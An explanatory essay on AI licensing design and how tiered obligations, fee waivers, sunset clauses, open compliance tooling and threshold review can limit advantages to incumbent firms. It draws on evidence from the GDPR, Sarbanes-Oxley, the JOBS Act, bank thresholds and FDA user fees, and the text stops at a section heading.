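# Tiered obligations and entrant protections in AI licensing

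## What AI licensing is, why it can favour leading firms, and five ways to limit that

AI licensing bars developers from building or releasing certain AI systems until a public authority has approved the firm or the system. Governments already license vaccines, nuclear reactors, doctors and, in some American states, gun owners. Proposals to license advanced AI have circulated since 2023, and some leading AI firms have backed them. Licensing can stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it, but it can also protect incumbents (firms already established in a market when a rule arrives) from entrants (firms trying to get in or to grow into rivals). Five design features aim to limit this protection of incumbents: obligations tiered by size or risk, fee waivers for small developers, sunset clauses, open compliance tooling and regular review of thresholds.

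### Licences, registers, disclosures and audits

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, sort American proposals for AI regulation into four kinds. Under a disclosure rule, developers tell users or the public certain facts about a system. Under a registration rule, they tell the government that the firm or the model exists. Under an audit rule, an auditor checks the system against a standard. Only licensing forbids the activity until an authority approves it. American arms exporters, for example, must register with the federal government, but registration doesn't entitle them to export anything, so they also need a licence.

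A scheme called registration can in practice be licensing. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs costs and benefits before it allows a product onto the market. Regulators can also combine the four tools. Under several proposals for AI licences, the developer would have to register the model, hand over test results and accept audits to get approval.

Proposals also differ in what the authority would approve and when. Some would license the developer, while others would license each model. Some would require approval before release. Others would require it before training starts, because someone could steal a model, or its developer could use it internally, even if it is never released. Approval before training covers more dangers, but new firms have the least money at that stage. Because developers constantly update their models, the authority also has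 to decide how large a change requires a new application.

The EU's AI Act and the recent laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to document, publish and report. Like most AI laws now in force, they are not licensing laws, but they use thresholds, which a licensing law would also need. A threshold is a level of revenue, staff or training compute that separates one tier of firms or models from the next, and each tier has its own obligations. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often given in FLOP (10^26 is a typical figure), and a frontier developer is a firm that trains models above a law's compute threshold. Where to set a threshold and how firms near it behave are much the same problems whether firms above it must file a report or get a licence. The existing laws are therefore useful evidence about licensing, though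 they probably understate its burden, since filing a report is easier than waiting for permission.

### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Suppose that a licence costs 5 million dollars to obtain, including the application fee, lawyers, safety staff, outside testers and paperwork. Much of that work takes a small firm as long as a large one. The fixed compliance cost is the part of the total that does not shrink with the size of the firm; assume that it is the whole 5 million. A firm with sales of 1 billion dollars a year spends half a percent of its sales on the licence, while a firm with sales of 10 million spends half of its sales. If both normally keep 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, the large firm's profit falls from 200 million to 195 million dollars, and the small firm goes from a profit of 2 million to a loss of 3 million.

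A firm that has not yet entered the market has no sales over which to spread the cost, only a forecast. Let p be its chance of success, V the profit that a successful product would earn over its life, C the cost of developing the product and L the cost of the licence. Entry makes sense if

p × V > C + L

If a start-up must spend 10 million dollars on development for a one-in-five chance of earning 70 million, its expected earnings of 14 million exceed its costs, so it goes ahead. If it must also buy a 5 million dollar licence, its costs rise to 15 million and it stays out. Because only one in five such ventures succeeds, each success has to cover the cost of five licences. The licence therefore raises the earnings a successful venture needs to justify entry by 25 million dollars, from 50 million to 75 million.

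Waiting for a licence also costs money. Guha and colleagues cite figures showing that the US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 10.1 months on standard drug applications in 2018, compared with 2.8 years for all applications between 1986 and 1992. Some researchers suspect that the agency gained speed by accepting weaker evidence. An AI start-up that spends 1 million dollars a month on salaries and rented computers would spend about 10 million during a ten-month review, twice the price of the licence. An incumbent would wait just as long but could keep selling its existing model.

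The authority may also refuse the licence, which can put a firm with only one product out of business, while a large firm would still have others to sell. If the start-up puts its chance of approval at 80 percent and includes the cost of waiting, it needs a prize of about 156 million dollars for entry to make sense, more than double the 70 million it was hoping for.

### Evidence from the GDPR

Nobody has yet run a licensing scheme for general-purpose AI long enough to measure its effect on competition. The best-studied substitute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It imposed nearly the same duties on organisations of every size that handle the personal data of people in the EU. They must secure the data, justify its use, answer people's requests for it and report breaches. The maximum fine also weighs more heavily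 on small firms relative to their revenue. It is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, so every firm with revenue below 500 million euros faces the same ceiling. Regulators have seldom imposed fines near the maximum. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a literature review, reports that most fines were 10,000 euros or less.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the average site used 15 percent fewer vendors, down from 14.5 to 12.4. Market concentration rose by 17 percent,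 from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared market shares and runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Among advertising vendors the index rose by 25 percent, and when a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time.

By the end of 2018, vendor numbers and concentration across the whole market had returned to their earlier levels, but concentration in advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most, was still 6.3 percent higher. Johnson and colleagues trusted the one-week figures more than the later ones, because vendor use had been growing for years and they had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so the rebound may partly reflect websites worrying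 less about a law that nobody enforced against them. The team had data on market shares but not on prices.

Another difference is that the likely mechanism in this market was customer choice rather than fixed costs. Websites had to decide which vendors to keep, and they may have judged the large ones better or legally safer. A hospital choosing an AI supplier could reason the same way about a newcomer without a licence. Exempting the newcomer from the licence would not reduce the hospital's doubts and might add to them.

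Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, start from an entry condition like the one above. In their model, the GDPR raises the cost of developing an app and lowers the revenue from it. Developers know what their existing apps earn and withdraw those that would cost more than that to bring into compliance, but they have to guess what a new idea would earn, so they abandon some that would have succeeded. The researchers followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Around the time the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the entry of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The apps that disappeared together accounted for an average of only 3.3 percent of usage, so few people can have missed them. The drop in new apps matters more, because the number reaching 100,000 installations fell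 by 40 percent. Of 650 German developers surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already developed.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), computer scientists at the University of Oxford, replied in *Response* that Google had done much of this itself. In December 2017, Google announced that it would remove apps built for outdated versions of Android. In late March 2018, eight weeks before GDPR enforcement began, its store lost 116,654 apps in one day. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, shows no comparable drop.

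The objection badly weakens the figure for exit. It weakens the figure for entry less, because Janßen and colleagues found that the flow of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up cannot be the reason. However, the number of new apps began to fall before enforcement. The team thinks developers were anticipating it, but the fall could also be a trend with some other cause. Comparing countries did not settle the matter, since 42.1 percent of apps made in the EU disappeared in the year after the law took effect, against 37.7 to 50 percent in six countries outside it. A fall in new apps could also include fewer side projects from large companies, so it does not necessarily mean that fewer firms entered the market.

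Johnson's review of the wider literature likewise lists half a dozen studies in which the GDPR harmed smaller firms more than larger ones. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimates that profits fell by 8 percent at firms exposed to the law and by almost twice that at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. On uncertainty, Johnson describes research that found 26 percent fewer venture investments in EU technology firms after enforcement began, with young firms among the worst hit. Foreign investors pulled back more than local ones, perhaps because they found it harder to judge what the law would cost. The GDPR did not require firms to wait for approval, so none of these studies measures the effects of delay.

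### Stigler, rivals' costs and the bootleggers

In 1971, the economist George Stigler developed a theory from the suspicion that rules favour large firms because those firms asked for them. As Carrigan and Coglianese recount in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, he argued that an industry acquires its regulation and that the regulation "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, firms get regulation from government much as they would buy any other product, and Carrigan and Coglianese note in an article on the same work that one of its uses is to create barriers for potential competitors. Readers came to identify the theory with regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, although Stigler's article never uses the phrase. ProMarket (2021), the publication of the University of Chicago's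 Stigler Center, points out that industries have fought new rules too often for the theory to explain the origin of all regulation. Another ProMarket retrospective lists overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article.

A firm may want a rule that costs it money if the rule also weakens its competitors. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose the licence that costs the large firm in the earlier example 5 million dollars also drives out several small competitors, and the large firm can then charge 2 percent more without losing customers. On sales of 1 billion dollars, it takes in an extra 20 million and comes out 15 million ahead. The firm gains whenever the extra revenue from higher prices exceeds its own cost of complying with the rule. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, sees this risk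 in AI regulation and also gives a political reason to expect it. Incumbents have already paid to organise their lobbying, while entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market have hardly anyone to speak for them.

Naked self-interest makes a poor public argument, however, and it helps to have allies with a moral one. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, supported them because, as Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, the laws took away their legal competition for a day. The Baptists' moral case therefore served the bootleggers' financial interest. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, noticed that the arrangement also suited the officials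 who ran it. A simple rule that applies to everybody leaves them fewer chances to make a mistake, is cheap to enforce, and has "a false ring of fairness". Tiered obligations would require regulators to give up those advantages.

A rule can help incumbents even when no bootlegger is behind it, so the story is not enough to support the accusation people often use it to make. The GDPR was meant to protect privacy, yet Google's share of the advertising vendors' market grew in the first week because thousands of websites each made a cautious choice. The R Street Institute itself grants that many AI safety advocates are sincere and that a firm may share their concerns.

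A self-interested backer does not make a rule wrong, either. Whether bars should close on Sunday depends on how Sunday drinking affects people, not on whether the bootleggers profit. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher probability that a state will license health occupations. They also cite studies in which licensing improved the quality of care in previously unregulated branches of medicine. The same licensing rule can result from lobbying and still improve care.

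### The five safeguards and the cost each removes

Tiered obligations remove the fixed compliance cost for the firms it harms most. Firms or models below the lowest threshold have few or no obligations, so L falls to zero for the start-up in the example and entry is profitable again. A complete exemption also removes the wait, which none of the other four measures is certain to do. But the whole cost returns when a firm outgrows its tier, so firms may stay just below the threshold, a response known as bunching. An on-ramp, which gives firms that have newly entered a tier extra time or lighter duties, makes the increase more gradual.

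A fee waiver exempts small firms from all or part of the charge for an application, registration or licence. Waivers are easy to write into law, but it is also easy to overestimate how much they help. If the fee is $500,000 of the $5 million cost, a small firm with a full waiver must still pay $4.5 million.

Open compliance tooling is meant to reduce that remainder. It consists of free, public software, templates and tests that firms can use to show they meet a rule, so that somebody pays once for work that every firm would otherwise pay for separately. Yandle expected little from regulatory reform in general but thought paperwork was the best place to try, because cutting it saves regulators and firms money and leaves nobody worse off. That view is too hopeful for a market in which the paperwork is itself the barrier, because an incumbent loses some of its advantage when compliance becomes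 cheap for its rivals.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to limit the harm from rules that have outlived their purpose. Yandle argues that regulations are rarely repealed because they result from hard-won political bargains, and those who gain from them defend them. A sunset clause forces those defenders to win a new vote. They may well win it, since the rule's moral supporters and those who profit from it (the "Baptists and bootleggers") can both lobby for renewal. Until then, the expiry date adds to investors' uncertainty.

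Threshold review is a scheduled reconsideration of the line between tiers, needed because the effect of a fixed threshold changes over time. Suppose a legislature sets a compute threshold that only the five largest developers exceed. As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms will cross it and take on duties written for the largest developers. Better training methods, meanwhile, let developers build equally capable models with less compute, below the threshold. A review may therefore have to raise the threshold to protect entrants or lower it to protect safety, and both needs can arise in the same year.

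### Small firms can build dangerous models

Easing obligations for small AI firms carries risk, because the harm a model can do does not depend on its developer's sales. Guha and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model, running on an in-house server, to search for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates above the toxicity threshold they had chosen, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. A licensing threshold based on revenue or on very large training runs would not have covered that model.

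The same essay criticises a 2023 Senate bill that would have required licences only from dominant platforms, defined by user numbers and sales. OpenAI was relatively obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a test of market power would have missed it before then. The essay argues that compute thresholds have a similar gap, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones.

A small developer may also have less reason to be careful. A company with $10 million in assets cannot pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent for it than for a firm with $1 billion to lose.

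Regulators could assign models to tiers by what they can do rather than by the size of the firm. Capability tests would let fewer dangerous models through than thresholds based on revenue or training compute, which are cheap to measure. But someone would have to test every model to find its tier, including the models of firms that turn out to have no further obligations. That testing is a fixed compliance cost, which small firms can least afford unless the state or a free public tool covers it.

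## Size thresholds in American company and banking law

Economists have most closely studied how firms react to size thresholds in finance, where Congress has set thresholds for decades and listed companies publish the figures that determine whether they are above or below them.

### The cost of the Sarbanes-Oxley audit

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404, a listed company's managers must assess each year whether its internal controls work. These are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. An outside auditor must then attest to the managers' assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, repeatedly postponed both duties for companies with a public float below 75 million dollars. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors,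 managers or large shareholders. Small companies eventually had to make the managers' assessment, but in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's attestation.

The exemption was a response to the fixed cost of compliance. According to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, the median audit fee for 2004 was 1.14 percent of revenue at companies worth less than 75 million dollars and 0.13 percent at those worth more than 1 billion. These figures cover companies that filed reports on their controls.

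Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of the threshold to isolate the rule's effect. Some might have reduced their float to escape the rule, so Iliev predicted each company's float in 2004 from its float in 2002, when nobody yet had a reason to manipulate it. A draft of the study, quoted in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), put average annual audit fees at $882,300 for companies subject to the rule, up from $370,700. The published version found that these companies reported their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but that compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

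Those were the first years, when few auditors knew the new rules. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed 120 papers and concluded that costs had since fallen. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), by Congress's audit office, GAO, followed 98 companies that had recently lost the exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. That figure leaves out staff time and software. One biotechnology company told GAO that it expected its audit fees to double to $1 million and its internal costs to rise by $400,000.

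McCallen and colleagues, writing on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, are less convinced that the burden has eased. They estimate that among companies with a float between $25 million and $125 million, those under the rule paid 50 percent more in audit fees from 2004 to 2015 than exempt ones. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then widened again when regulators began to inspect these audits more strictly. The cost of crossing a threshold can therefore change a lot while the law stays the same.

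Ettredge and two co-authors found that audit fees rose even for exempt companies because the act increased demand for auditors, as the University of Kansas' *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation* reports. AI licensing could have the same effect. Few people can test an advanced model for dangerous capabilities, and if the largest developers had to hire them, an exempt start-up that wanted a test to reassure its customers would pay more for it.

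The exemption may also have hurt investors. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved 388 million dollars in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that operating performance was 719 million dollars lower at companies that had misreported their controls and did not fix the weaknesses. McCallen and colleagues, however, found no evidence that the audit made accounts more reliable. They studied companies near the threshold, while Ge and colleagues added up losses across exempt companies, many of them much smaller, so the audit may help most at small companies, which are least able to afford it.

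### The arithmetic of crossing a threshold

Suppose that a law costs a firm 5 million dollars a year once its sales pass 100 million, and that the firm makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. With sales of exactly 100 million it earns 10 million. If it sells slightly more, its profit drops to about 5 million. To recover the missing 5 million at 10 cents a dollar, it needs another 50 million in sales:

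extra sales needed = annual cost of crossing ÷ profit per dollar of sales

A firm that could grow to 120 million would earn more by stopping at 100 million. Crossing that threshold is profitable only for a firm that expects to grow past 150 million.

The 50 million is the same wherever the threshold lies. It means growing by half for a firm at a threshold of 100 million, but only by 5 percent for a firm at a threshold of 1 billion, which many firms manage in a year. A legislature can therefore make bunching less tempting by setting a high threshold, but this exempts more firms.

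Another option is to raise the cost gradually with sales. Suppose the firm pays 5 cents for each dollar of sales between $100 million and $200 million, reaching the full $5 million only at $200 million. The table's figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Sales | Profit with no rule | Profit with a sudden step | Profit with a gradual schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 120 | 12 | 7 | 11 |
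| 150 | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Under the gradual schedule, a firm always earns more by growing. But growth between 100 and 200 million brings in only half as much profit as before, so the incentive to expand is weaker over a wider range of sizes.

Such a schedule works easily for a fee but not for a licence, because a firm cannot obtain part of an approval. However, a legislature can split the duties and start each at a different firm size, as American law now does with the two parts of section 404. It can also give a growing firm more time to comply.

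### How many firms stay small

Some companies did react to the 75 million dollar threshold. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared exempt companies with fairly small ones that had already crossed it. The larger companies had little to gain from shrinking slightly, because for most of the period a company could return to the lower tier only if its revenue and float stayed below 25 million dollars for two years. After the act, exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, relative to the larger companies and to the difference between the two groups before the act.

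Exempt companies also seem to have timed bad news to stay below the threshold. The SEC's test used the float on the last trading day of a company's second fiscal quarter, and in that quarter exempt companies disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. The researchers estimate that exempt status made a company 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below the threshold a year later. It is unclear from the study whether managers wanted to save shareholders money or to keep auditors from examining managers' perks.

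Few companies went to this trouble. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected the public float that companies reported in their annual filings from 1993 to 2015 and counted how many fell just below $75 million. Before 2003 there was no bunching. From 2003 to 2015 there were 151 more observations (each being one company in one year) than the 1,121 expected from a smooth distribution. Nearly all of the excess dates from before 2010.

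Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010, which raised the value of staying below the threshold. If the audit had remained as expensive as in the first years, bunching should have increased. Dharmapala concludes that critics probably exaggerate the burden, but notes that few firms will bunch if holding down their float is expensive. Bunching may also have failed to increase because young companies had a separate exemption from 2012 and less need to stay small.

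Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found bunching at three thresholds in securities law: 25 million, 75 million and 700 million. In their data, companies kept their float down mainly by replacing shares with debt and did not change their operations. That conflicts with the fall in investment that Gao and colleagues report. The difference matters for policy because a company that borrows instead of issuing shares can still grow, while one that cancels a factory to stay small competes less with larger firms.

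An AI developer chooses the size of a training run in advance, so it could respond to a compute threshold more precisely than a company can manage its share price. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer that had planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 can stop at 0.99 × 10^26 with little effect on its progress. Such bunching would leave models almost as capable as the regulated ones without the same safeguards.

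French labour law is the best-measured case of a threshold suppressing growth. Many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council, and far more firms have 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. In their model, abler managers run larger firms, and without the threshold the number of firms would decline smoothly as size increases. They could therefore use the surplus of firms just below 50 employees and the shortage just above to infer how much firms will give up to avoid the duties.

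The estimated cost of the duties is equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Only part of this loss comes from firms that stop at 49 employees. Every larger firm also pays the cost and hires fewer people because of it. If wages don't fall, some of the people those firms would have hired stay unemployed. The main beneficiaries are small firms, which remain exempt. The estimate does not count what workers gain from the duties, so it cannot settle whether France should repeal them. It does show that a tier can protect existing small firms at the expense of those trying to grow larger.

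### The JOBS Act on-ramp

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 relaxes some requirements for newly listed companies, subject to limits on both size and time. A company with annual revenue below a cap, now 1.235 billion dollars, can be an "emerging growth company" for up to five years. During that time it needs no auditor's attestation of its internal controls, can delay adopting some new accounting standards and can disclose less about executives' pay. It can also file its listing documents confidentially at first and sound out large investors before committing to a listing.

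A company that outgrows the limits loses this relief early. GAO cites a study in which 17 of 40 firms had lost it within two years of listing. The relief therefore ends soonest for companies that grow quickly, which are also the most likely to challenge incumbents.

Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, estimated that the act led to 21 additional stock market listings a year, an increase of 25 percent, after allowing for market conditions. The increase was largest among biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, whose competitors can learn a lot from what they disclose. These companies were also more likely to use the confidential filing and the early talks with investors, which let a company find out whether a listing is likely to succeed before it reveals its plans to rivals. An AI licensing authority could offer something similar, without reducing safety,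 by giving developers a confidential opinion before they apply.

GAO considers the act's effect on listings unclear because nobody knows how many of these companies would have listed anyway, and several reforms took effect together. Ewens and colleagues found that regulation explains little of the long decline in American listings. They estimate that removing the whole Sarbanes-Oxley Act would have raised a venture-backed company's chance of listing in a given year from 0.95 to 0.96 percent, because many candidates were already small enough to be exempt. Removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised it to 1.4 percent, which accounts for only 7.4 percent of the decline since 2000. A wider exemption would therefore not address most of what keeps these companies from listing.

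Weaker disclosure also has drawbacks. Studies reviewed by GAO found that emerging growth companies sold their shares at a larger discount when they listed, and that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices was wider afterwards. Investors were less sure what the shares were worth. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 4 percent of these companies a year had to correct a material error in their accounts, compared with 2.5 percent of other exempt companies. Some of that difference is probably because emerging growth companies are younger.

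An exempt company can try to remove the doubt by paying for the audit voluntarily. Since 2020 the SEC's annual report form has included a box that shows whether a company has had the audit. Two credit rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary audit would raise their confidence in a company's reporting, while a third thought it might make no difference to the rating. A similar voluntary option could help an exempt AI start-up whose customers hesitate to buy from an unlicensed firm.

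Congress and the SEC are now considering much wider relief. A House bill that Representative Bryan Steil introduced in May 2025 would raise the revenue cap to 3 billion dollars and lengthen the on-ramp from five years to ten, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation. The SEC's May 2026 proposal goes further and would require the auditor's attestation only for companies with a public float of at least 2 billion dollars, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings*. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that about 81 percent of the domestic companies analysed would get the lighter duties, and that relief designed as a temporary on-ramp would become the permanent default.

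According to Mondaq's *SEC proposes to simplify filer status for public companies*, the proposal would also measure size using the average share price over ten trading days, and a company would enter the top tier only after exceeding the threshold two years in a row. Averaging makes it harder to avoid the tier with one well-timed piece of bad news. The two-year condition is meant to stop companies from moving repeatedly between tiers, but it also makes avoidance easier, because a company that dips below the threshold every other year would never enter the top tier. An AI law based on annual revenue would face the same trade-off.

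### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

In banking, a threshold that is too high can endanger people who have no stake in the firm. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed banking groups with at least 50 billion dollars in assets under stricter supervision. They had to undergo stress tests, which simulate a bank's losses in a crisis, and meet tougher standards for holding cash and easily sold assets. Smaller banks complained that Congress had written these rules for Wall Street. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to 250 billion dollars and let the Federal Reserve decide which duties to keep for banks with between 100 billion and 250 billion. In 2019 the Fed issued rules that kept a lighter set of duties for those banks.

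Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked the Senate for a higher threshold in 2015, when the regional bank had about 40 billion dollars in assets and was growing towards 50 billion. Its parent company's assets grew from 71 billion dollars at the end of 2019 to 211 billion at the end of 2021, as technology start-ups deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of 1.8 billion dollars on bond sales. Depositors withdrew 42 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another 100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

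The Federal Reserve published its own review in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to manage basic risks, and the Fed's supervisors for being slow to see the problems and insist on fixes. It also found that the 2019 rules and a less assertive style of supervision had made matters worse. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that it would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Under the rules in force, transition periods delayed the bank's first Fed stress test until 2024, three years after it had passed 100 billion dollars in assets.

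Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Fed when it wrote the 2019 rules, denied that they were to blame. Others who defended lighter rules for mid-sized banks also blamed management and supervision. Their view has considerable support. A bank of any size should notice that its bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and supervisors already had the power to act. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. An earlier stress test might have missed the danger, because the Fed's severe scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would fall.

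The speed of the run also supports their case. The withdrawals of 9 March and those expected the next day together came to 142 billion dollars, more than 80 percent of the bank's deposits, and the 30-day liquidity standard is based on far smaller outflows. Barr conceded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though he thought they would have made the bank more resilient. The liquidity figures give that view some support, because a shortfall in December would have obliged managers to start fixing it about three months before the run.

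The transition periods are harder to defend than the higher threshold. They gave banks time to prepare for stricter duties, on the assumption that banks would grow slowly enough for the delay to be safe, but Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size within two years. The review therefore called for supervision to intensify sooner when a bank grows fast. An AI developer can grow even faster, so a fixed-term on-ramp should also end early if the firm's models reach a dangerous level of capability, much as a company loses its relief under the JOBS Act when its revenue passes the cap.

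## Fee waivers and renewal dates in drug and chemical licensing

American drug makers need a licence from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for every new medicine. They pay a fee to apply, under a law that expires every five years. The FDA has long experience of both fee waivers and sunset clauses, and proposals for AI licensing often use it as a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, cites the FDA as a precedent for making developers get approval before they train or release their most powerful models.

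### What the application fee pays for

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 allowed the FDA to charge drug makers for reviews that taxpayers had previously funded. In return, the agency committed to deadlines. Reviews have since become much faster, as the figures from Guha and colleagues showed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, credits the fees with cutting the wait from an average of more than 29 months to a median of 12 for a standard application in its letter *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Other things also changed over those years, so the fees probably do not explain the whole improvement.

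A fee that pays for more reviewers can save an entrant more than it costs. The start-up in the first section's example spent 1 million dollars a month while it waited. If its review took 12 months instead of 29, it would save 17 million dollars, almost four times the FDA's current fee.

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists an application fee of $4,600,753 for a drug application that needs clinical data and half as much for one that does not. After approval, a firm also pays an annual program fee of $416,857 for each product, up to five per application. FDA's *Assessing User Fees Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments of 2017* (2020) explains that the law sets the two charges so that program fees bring in 80 percent of the revenue and application fees 20 percent.

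The split between application fees and program fees protects entrants even before any waiver applies. Established firms with many products on the market pay most of the agency's bill, while a newcomer pays most of its share after it has something to sell. One product's program fees take 11 years to add up to its application fee. An AI licensing authority could likewise raise most of its money from models already in use.

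Fees covered 77 percent of the cost of drug review in the year to September 2025, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Congress paid the rest. The FDA may spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on reviews, set at the 1997 level and adjusted for inflation. Without that condition, Congress could gradually withdraw its funding and leave the industry to pay for the reviews.

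### Who gets the small-business waiver

The FDA can waive the fee for a firm's first marketing application if the firm has fewer than 500 employees and no approved product, according to minutes of a meeting with industry (FDA, 2025). The employee count includes affiliates, meaning any business that controls the applicant, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A Pfizer subsidiary with 40 employees would therefore pay the full fee.

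The waiver does not cover program fees, and it applies only once, so a firm pays the full price for its second drug.

The FDA granted ten small-business waivers in the year to September 2025, down from between 14.5 and 24 in each of the previous six years. (The agency counts a half-fee application as half, so the number of firms may be slightly higher.) Over the seven years, these waivers covered about 14 percent of applications. Orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, made up 37 percent. They are exempt from the application fee whatever the size of the firm, so most of the relief depends on the type of product.

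Other applicants pay for these exemptions. The FDA sets the fee by dividing a revenue target by the number of fee-paying applications it expects. In the 2025 fiscal year, it aimed to raise $296 million from application fees, at about $4.3 million each. If it had charged for all 119 applications, the fee could have been about $2.5 million. A small firm applying for its second drug therefore helps pay for the review of a large firm's orphan drug.

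The FDA can also waive a fee that would be a significant barrier to innovation, but the law firm WSGR notes that it generally refuses to do so for companies with more than 20 million dollars in working capital, including that of affiliates. A firm that has just raised money for its next trial may well exceed that amount.

Other FDA programmes use tiers instead of a complete waiver. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, lists annual fees for makers of generic drugs of $192,729 for a small firm, $770,916 for a medium one and $1,927,291 for a large one. The law defines these sizes by the number of generics a firm has had approved, and the sixth approval moves a firm from small to medium, which adds $578,187 to its annual fee. Medical device makers that qualify as small businesses pay a quarter of the full fee for a major application.

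### How much of the barrier a waiver removes

The application fee is small compared with the cost of clinical trials. *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials* (Moore et al., 2020) estimated that the decisive trials for a new drug cost a median of 48 million dollars. If a firm spends that much on trials and 4.6 million on the fee, a waiver removes about 9 percent of the total. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) put the full cost of developing a drug at around 1 billion dollars, including failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. The fee is about half a percent of that amount.

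The timing of the fee makes the waiver even less important to someone deciding whether to start a drug company. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and most of the others fail before their makers apply. At the outset, the expected cost of a 4.6 million dollar fee is therefore only about half a million. *For PDUFA VIII, the most valuable incentive may be time*, an opinion article in BioSpace, similarly argues that fee discounts reach a firm years after the decisions they are supposed to influence, and that a faster process would be worth more to a small biotechnology company.

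A waiver can still help a firm that has spent nearly all its money by the time it applies. In July 2025 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, said that lower fees would reduce the barrier for small companies and individual inventors (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). But even if the FDA abolished the fee, a newcomer would need tens of millions of dollars for trials.

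### The five-year renewal

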